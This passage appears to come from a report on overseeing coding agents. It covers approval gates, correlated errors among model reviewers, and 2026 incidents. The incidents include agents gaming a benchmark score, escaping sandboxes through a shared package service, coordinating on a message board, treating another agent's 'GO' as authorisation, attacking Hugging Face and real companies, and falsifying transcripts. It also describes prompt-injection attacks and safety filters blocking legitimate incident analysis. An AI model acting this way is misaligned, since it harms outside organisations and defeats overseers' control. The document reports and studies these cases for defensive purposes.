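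These figures also show that a tired person would add little to auto mode's checks. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. If either a tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer protecting a live payments system might be more careful. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

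Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in both companies' products. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the test could show little benefit from auto mode. Auto-review had a clearer effect, reducing the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

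Most published performance figures come from the companies that sell the tools. After Anthropic's August results, the programmer Simon Willison asked in a blog post for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). Outside researchers have since found smaller benefits, as did an earlier independent test.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Claude Code completed 38 safely without a check and 42 with auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks that could lead to harm, and on another 102 in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. The study used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's version.

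| What went wrong | No check | Person | Model approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous command allowed (Anthropic) | not tested | 86.4% | 11.0% |
| Serious unrequested harm in flagged sessions (Anthropic) | not tested | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 19.0% | not tested | 5.8% |
| Ambiguous task not completed safely (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | not tested | 67.2% |
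| Task ended in harm (Wu and colleagues) | 19.7% | not tested | 14.8% |
| Harm hidden in a tool occurred (Wu and colleagues) | 71.6% | not tested | 62.7% |

The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. Wu and colleagues' unchecked agent also ran in different software from auto mode, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers in these studies did not compare Auto-review directly with human approvers.

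### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on tasks that included ambiguous requests, such as to cancel old jobs without specifying which ones. Of the 142 actions they considered unauthorised, auto mode let 115 through (81%). It did not check 51 of these because they were edits to files in the project folder, and it missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did check. Ji and colleagues caution that this was a stress test and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

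In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The checkers approved 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also blocked 10% to 37% of authorised actions. The study found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

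The main problem was missing information. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, one request to delete old files did not say that the agent had to leave other people's files alone. The person who made the request might already know such a rule, which gives them an advantage over any model, provided they read what the agent is about to do.

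Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change. When the checkers judged the same actions again, they missed only 8% to 26% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 2% to 3% of the authorised ones. In 384 new runs with these limits stated, the agents proposed no unauthorised actions.

Using a stronger checker without stating the limits did not reliably reduce misses. There was no reduction for Codex or Qwen Code, and misses fell for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

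Clearer policies also helped in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which tested models from several developers. When the policy included examples as well as definitions, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 caught 98.5% of violations, up from 86.4%, and its false alarm rate fell from 1.12% to 0.37%.

A checker needs to know what an action affects as well as what the limits are. Yang and colleagues found that checkers that knew the limits missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they could not read earlier tool results, and 4% when they could. Auto mode withholds tool results from its checker to protect it from hostile text, which makes some honest mistakes harder to catch.

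A checker can also approve an action it has identified as lacking authority. When the limits were stated, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions low on authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

The payments company could list which files, jobs and servers an agent may touch. This is easier than specifying everything a correct fix must do, but the company could still leave out an important limit. Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so none were missing. They also tested only agents that had overstepped while working on harmless requests, not hijacked or hostile agents.

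### Whether models miss the same things

*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents replace human reviewers altogether and that several models must agree before a change goes through. It acknowledges that models from one family may share blind spots. Text accompanying a change can also sway model reviewers. If several reviewers have the same weakness, a single cause can make them all approve a bad change (common-cause failure).

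Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are after allowing for their accuracy. Two very accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. The measure removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65.3% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than independent models would and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

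Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. An approver might likewise accept a faulty payments fix because it would have made the same mistake.

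Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Their comparison used multiple-choice questions and older models, so the size of the effect in current code review is unknown. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern for accurate models. In that study, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

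Adding more models therefore helps less than their number suggests. If *n* models make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth roughly this many independent votes:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation (*φ*) of 0.391 between the errors of nine models, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one if their errors were independent.

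A majority vote can even do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests that investigating any objection might work better for a gate than counting votes, though it would mean handling more false alarms.

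### Reviewers from another developer

The agent and its checker came from the same developer in all three products that Yang and colleagues tested, and Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. An obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this reduces shared errors, using 15 models from five families. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is:

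P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

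The payments illustration shows why the effect is small. If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful changes and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, about 10% of harmful changes get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to about 8%. Lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 15% instead reduces it to about 7%. The reviewers' accuracy can therefore matter more than which developer made them.

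Gorbett and colleagues studied fixed claims, not code, and none of the models was trying to deceive another. Their experiments also did not test whether a reviewer model from a different developer is more useful against a misaligned proposer. It might be, because a fault in one company's training may not exist in the other's.

A code reviewer can add errors as well as fix them, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) evaluates reviewers by whether the final program is more correct than the original draft.

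### Rules, observed effects and people

A fixed rule has no judgement for hostile text to influence. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands outright and let auto mode judge the rest. But a rule that examines only a command's text can miss what the command does. Wu and colleagues tested CARE, which applies fixed rules and asks a model about unclear cases. With CARE, harm occurred in 15.0% of their main tasks, about the same as with auto mode, and in 69.6% of tasks where the harm was hidden in a tool.

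Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, gives the approver better evidence. It runs each command in a sandbox without network access, then shows a model which files changed and what the command tried to reach. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the previous state. The rate of harm fell to 6.7% on the main tasks and 7.8% on those with hidden harm.

Caper blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the ones with hidden harm. Without the report on a command's effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of them. Similarly, people in *Looks Fine to Me* usually recognised a defect once they had evidence that exposed it. But Caper cannot undo effects outside the sandbox, and Wu and colleagues did not test it against adaptive attackers.

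People can still review actions that a model refuses, but this review cannot correct a mistaken approval. In OpenAI's example, the user was asked about 3 of the 720 requests and would not have known if one of the 713 approvals was wrong.

If designers or operators choose which actions always need human approval, as the six agencies advise, review of those actions does not depend on a model flagging them. One Nuro engineer does something similar by switching off auto mode for work that affects other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

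## Incidents in which isolation failed

A person or model reviewing actions can refuse only those submitted for approval. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic several times reached systems that their isolation should have blocked, and nobody had approved it. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking skill, which had little in common with the payments company's bug fix, but their environments were more like a devbox because they gave a model the tools for a job and were meant to block access to everything else.

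### A service that all the agents shared

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which run whatever code an agent writes. In early 2026, many of these sandboxes had no internet access, and OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to have no contact with each other. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use a package service inside its research network. The service could reach the internet to download packages, and many agents shared a login to it.

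In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes ordinary training tasks that isolation had made impossible. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, and left a file in the service. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file for its task left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Other agents soon found such notes, added their own, and used the service as a message board.

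The agents created this first message board using access that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. In Lampson's terms, the package service was a storage channel. It had internet access, so it was not itself confined, and each sandbox was only as secure as the service. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to get online, partly with information from the message board.

### Warnings before the intrusion

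At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that it escalated early warnings poorly. The leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a test in which agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. They had the evidence but made the wrong decision, as did the Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about training environments. OpenAI does not explain the staff's reasoning. One guess is that unusual network activity looked normal in a hacking test.

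The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that came up on the message board during the later intrusion, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

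OpenAI concludes that agents need a safe way to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Stripe provides one by returning work to an engineer after a second failed round of tests. Without such a rule, a payments agent given a test that no correct fix could pass would have a reason to look for other ways to pass it.

On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it stopped working. While restoring it, staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control. They rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, blocked the flaw and removed the shared login from new work. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way online and started a new message board, which required only the permissions needed to install a package.

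### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

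The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them together with flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process its data sets, and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

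The agents wanted to pass ExploitGym without solving its tasks. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. On either explanation, the agents were misaligned proposers, because they were pursuing a score instead of the task their testers had set. They gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how they had obtained the answers.

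The agents also influenced one another. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. One agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The message resembled a prompt injection, except that it came from another agent instead of an outsider. A payments company that runs many agents should therefore prevent a message from one from counting as approval for another.

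On 13 July, agents opened a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. Nobody merged it, but it still triggered an automated job that ran code the agents had chosen. Requiring a person to approve each merge does not protect the machines that run tests before the merge. As a safeguard, automated jobs on code from GitHub's agent wait for a person's approval by default.

### How OpenAI found out

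Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents had separately gained administrator control of a research cluster. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two events.

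OpenAI began its full response 54 days after agents first used the package service to get online, and six days after the main attack on Hugging Face ended. The response might have begun later if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone.

OpenAI used monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the estimate was made in hindsight. An alert also might not have been enough, since staff had already received a correct warning in June and let a test continue.

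In June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. A new rule addresses that problem more directly. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Investigators may also be unable to trust an agent's own record of its work. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately receive. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. Either way, it is safer to record an agent's actions outside its sandbox, as the Airlock design does.

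METR's investigation did not cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's response. To analyse very long transcripts, METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

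### Environments left online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

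All six runs used environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. Because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, the environment was in fact online, so the models didn't have to break out of it to reach the internet.

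In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, before the registry's security systems removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

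OpenAI (2026) reports that its models also got online from Irregular's testing environment and broke into a real website. Both developers relied on the same supplier to keep the environment offline, so their seemingly independent safeguards suffered a common-cause failure.

At the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access but did not forbid it to use the internet. Because the statement was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to tell models not to use the internet instead of telling them that there is none. Mythos 5 sometimes disregarded such a ban in AISI's experiments, so the connection itself still has to be closed.

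In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had selected. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but the search could have missed incidents that the transcripts did not show or that its methods could not recognise.

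### Mistaken models or reckless ones

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. It reran parts of the incidents with different evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

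The research model that stopped may have done so by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did. By contrast, in its October 2026 assessment, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AISI incident as "a severe form of dishonesty".

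The false statement about the internet misled these models, but it doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Whether a model was honestly mistaken or merely looking for an excuse matters less to a company designing isolation than to someone training the model, because a closed connection would have prevented all four incidents in either case.

Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode do not receive the model's reasoning, but they would still have blocked only two of the three incidents.

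Anthropic had spent much of the spring improving its security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. OpenAI's reasoning monitors had a similar gap. Both developers had weaker monitoring in the tests where they deliberately switched off other safeguards.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every cyber evaluation that the sandbox is closed. Before a series of tests, it also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision and to confirm that each task has a solution. When Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources, but it did find various configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these had led to harm outside the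 sandbox.

### Data sent to an approved address

The sandbox for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, let private files out even though it worked as designed. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to addresses on an allowlist, including one that belongs to Anthropic because Cowork needs to contact the company's service.

An outsider reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder could make Claude send other files to someone else's Anthropic account. The program enforcing the allowlist let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic says the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data left. In its published account, Anthropic does not mention any customer who lost data this way.

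The allowlist checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there. It added a check that accepts only requests tied to the user's own session. This check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish requests that sent data to someone else's account from any other customer's requests.

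The payments company could make the same mistake with a code-hosting site. Its agent may need the site to read public code, but access to the same address may also let the agent publish the company's code in a stranger's account. The company could allow downloads and block uploads, or give the agent a copy of the code it needs and block access to the site.

Anthropic concludes more broadly that the weakest layer is often the one a company builds itself. Its standard virtual machines and sandboxing tools held up, while its own allowlist program failed. That conclusion doesn't fit OpenAI's case, in which agents got out through flaws in a package service that another company had developed. Even a mature, widely used component can be a poor barrier if nobody designed it to be one.

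Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor, because the virtual machine that contains Claude keeps out the security software that many companies run on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that logs don't replace live monitoring. A stronger sandbox may therefore delay the discovery of a leak through an approved address, unless the company adds monitoring inside the sandbox or at its edge.

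### A quick alert and a slow stop

OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes after July, but an agent got online again on 20 September. This was not a hacking test; the agent, a research model in training, was trying to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI had routed the agent's internet traffic to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a gap in the network filter let the agent reach a public chatbot.

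OpenAI had used a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to justify running the model. The argument relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the live internet, and although monitoring detected the contact that led to the alert, OpenAI later found serious gaps in its monitoring.

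According to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the top-level alert came about 12 minutes after the agent first received an outside reply, and a person began to examine it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but the mechanism failed, and staff were unsure whether it had worked. A later review found earlier attempts to reach outside services, some of which the monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Another monitor, meant to detect this kind of network activity, had excluded the agent's training environment.

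A person stopped the run after about two and a half hours, but the sources measure that time from different points. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts from the alert, while Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) counts from when the agent got online. By Forkast's count, the alert came after about 15 minutes and the run stopped about 150 minutes later, so an instant alert would have shortened the total by only about a tenth.

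In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents had regained internet access, but it began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. A company that measures only how quickly it detects a problem could miss a slow response after detection, the weakness that OpenAI discovered in September.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the system further. This was its second pause in training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough. The pause ended on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that its frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

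That is more than 250 times faster than in September, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order to stop. Part of September's delay came from confusion about whether the run had already stopped. The payments company needs a stop command that confirms the run has stopped, and its staff need to practise using it.

### Different failures need different remedies

| Case | Kind of proposer | What the developer assumed | What was false | Who noticed, and when | What changed |
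|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Misaligned, and influenced by other agents | The package service gave isolated agents only software packages | Agents could exchange messages through it and use its flaws to get online | OpenAI staff saw signs in late May; a security alert led to the full response 54 days after agents first got online through the service | OpenAI removed the service from that environment, added separate network barriers and extended monitoring to evaluations |
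| Anthropic's evaluations | Misled about its environment, and partly misaligned | The test environment was offline | It was online | Anthropic's reviews in July and August, up to about seven months later | Anthropic added live monitoring and asked testers to check isolation before each evaluation |
| Claude Cowork | Hijacked | Connections to Anthropic's own address were safe | The address also accepted files for other people's accounts | An outsider reported it; Anthropic gives no delay | Anthropic tied requests to the user's own session |
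| OpenAI in September | Misaligned | The model could not get online, and monitoring would detect any success | The network filter had a gap, and some monitoring did not cover it | Monitoring, after about 12 minutes; a person stopped the run about two and a half hours later | OpenAI paused its strongest models, cut off live internet access in frontier training and built a faster stop |

Misconfiguration explains the incidents in Anthropic's evaluations. The environment was meant to be closed, but people set it up open. This is the easiest failure to test for, because someone can try to make a connection before the agent starts. But one check is not enough. OpenAI warns that production environments change quickly, and that several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap.

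Flaws in trusted components caused much of the OpenAI incident in July. Nobody can test for every unknown flaw, so a company needs another barrier that does not depend on the same component. On 9 July, an agent took control of the machine underneath its sandbox and tried to get online, but OpenAI had a separate network control that blocked the connection. The agent then got around that control through the package service, which was an exception to both barriers. Reliability engineers would call the service a common cause because it could defeat both layers.

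In the Cowork case and the first OpenAI message board, the agents used routes that were open to them by design. Configuration checks and searches for software bugs can both miss such a failure, because nothing is misconfigured or broken. Designers have to check what else each permitted connection allows. Applying Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference would have exposed the message board in advance, because one agent's action could change what another later saw, but only if the analyst had included the package service in the mathematical model.

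The September incident fits more than one category, because the filter had a flaw and the agent also used a supporting network service for something other than its normal purpose. Blocking one such route helps, but OpenAI's experience between 5 and 8 July shows how soon agents can find another. Removing an unnecessary service or connection offers more protection than trying to list every way an agent might misuse it.

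Like OpenAI's sandbox, a payments sandbox probably needs packages, test tools and a way to submit code. The company could copy approved packages into each sandbox before the agent starts, so that agents never share a service they can write to. This would make some tasks slower or impossible, and the company would have to stop an agent that lacked a package instead of letting it look for a workaround.

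### Which incidents become public

These cases are not a random sample of sandboxes, because a failure that lets an agent attack another company gets reported, while successful isolation rarely does. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR listed 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The list shows that such behaviour is not confined to one event, but it can't show how common it is without a count of the times agents behaved properly.

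Reports of failures also include some successes. Hugging Face's access controls blocked some of the agents' attempts to reach further into its systems. In an account of a model that had misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI lists as a minor incident that the model tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. Some limit on its access had presumably held, but few people would have heard about it without that account.

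Anthropic counted six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But it chose those 141,006 runs because Claude might have been able to get online, and it has not published how many had an open connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate of attacks on outsiders among those runs was far higher. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents and that only about 1,200 joined the message board, but 700 of those were enough to do serious damage.

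Failures can also go unreported because nobody notices them. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, and found it only while gathering records for METR. Developers that search less thoroughly will find fewer incidents and may look safer. Undetected failures make isolation look better than it is, though the bias towards publishing failures could have the opposite effect. The published cases are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

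Several of the models also ran without safeguards that customers normally get. In the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's evaluations, developers had switched off cyber classifiers, and the tasks required hacking. OpenAI reports that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested, and ChatGPT's harness and system prompt sharply reduced the behaviour in later tests. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a payments agent would attack anyone.

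These incidents are better evidence about boundaries. Developers can safely switch off a classifier only if the sandbox works without it, and in these tests the sandbox was the safeguard meant to remain. Hacking tasks also do not explain every incident. OpenAI's first message board grew out of ordinary training tasks with missing files, and the September agent was only trying to find out who had written a blog post.

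## What developers, researchers and regulators conclude

People drew different lessons from the incidents of 2026. Some think companies should stop relying on a model to behave well and instead limit what it can reach. Others reply that agents have become too capable and too well connected for limits alone to contain them. Many security engineers blame how the developers had built the isolation, not the models or the idea of isolation.

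### Limiting what an agent can reach

In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic argued that a company that keeps extending a model's access needs to cap the damage the model can do, because safeguards that shape its behaviour sometimes fail. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine because it made developers more productive. But Anthropic does not think containment makes every model safe to release. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great.

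When Microsoft built an agent for its Azure cloud service, it moved the controls into the runtime, the software that carries out the model's actions. Jaloza (2026) explains in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, and that preserving its autonomy with permanent credentials increased the risk. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls controls that depend on predicting a model's behaviour "the wrong approach entirely", because nobody can list everything a model might try.

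Experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian show that model-level safeguards can perform badly when hostile text looks like ordinary business text. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, that clause contained a claim to authority that the user had not given, such as that company policy already allowed the assistant to reply. Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

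In the same study, training a model to resist prompt injection made it more likely to wrongly reply to emails that claimed authority. When the user had asked only for a summary, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B replied to 54% of these emails, and the trained version replied to 88%. Both are older models, so newer ones may do better. But the researchers also built an automated attacker that adjusted its claims to the situation, and it succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

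Model-level safeguards can also hinder people and agents trying to limit the damage. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack on Claude Code's auto mode worked 80% of the time. Willison notes that in a few runs Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that when Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the models' safety filters blocked the requests.

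The main objection to relying on limits is that they restrict only what their designers thought to specify. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The agent had permission to use the booking service, so it did not have to escape its isolation. The service checked which functions the agent could use but not whose reservations it could change.

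CoSAI recommends narrower permissions, each tied to a particular person, action and resource. An agent that issues refunds for the payments company could then refund only the customer whose complaint it was handling, and only up to the amount charged. This works well for actions the company can describe in advance. It does not help with the fix for double charges, because no permission can limit an agent to writing correct code.

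### Connected and capable agents

Useful agents need connections, and each connection weakens isolation. Anthropic's office agent can reach only the folder its user has chosen, until the user adds connectors to other services. Anthropic strongly favours containment, but it also had to loosen its original design, which ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. The product stopped working if the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out and left in only the code that the agent runs. Anthropic says this had little effect on security.

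Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned about agents exchanging messages. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mainly aims to assess other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes how OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents influenced one another through a message board, then imagines personal agents that belong to different people and communicate through email, Slack and shared documents. Green thinks these agents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a harmful program that spreads from one computer to another).

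Green adds that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although by the end of September nobody had seen one outside a laboratory. One could spread even if every sandbox involved worked as designed, because the agents would be using connections that their owners had approved. The payments company could reduce the danger by stopping agents that read public bug reports from writing where its other agents look for instructions.

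Anthropic expects related problems as agents store more memory. Hostile text saved in an agent's memory could affect it every time it starts. If an agent trusts another agent's summary more than the original text, it could also be more likely to follow an instruction from that text when the summary repeats it.

Capable agents may also break out of the isolated environment. The security company Trail of Bits studied whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape a virtual machine and concluded that an off-the-shelf one "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Such machines have too many features that an agent could exploit, including harmless-looking ones such as a display.

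The Trail of Bits finding conflicts with Anthropic's statement in May that its standard virtual machines had been dependable. Both may be right, since Anthropic was describing products in ordinary use and Trail of Bits was studying a model with specialised hacking skills. The Trail of Bits finding is more relevant to a payments company worried about a hijacked or misaligned agent.

OpenAI later had its strongest models attack its strengthened training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, says their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be separate. The tests were worthwhile because OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training, but they also show that expert designers had left flaws in a system they had just rebuilt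 with these agents in mind.

### A failure of alignment as well as security

OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to misaligned behaviour as well as a security failure. In August 2026 it called the attack a "warning shot" and named four behaviours that had contributed: cheating to raise a score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

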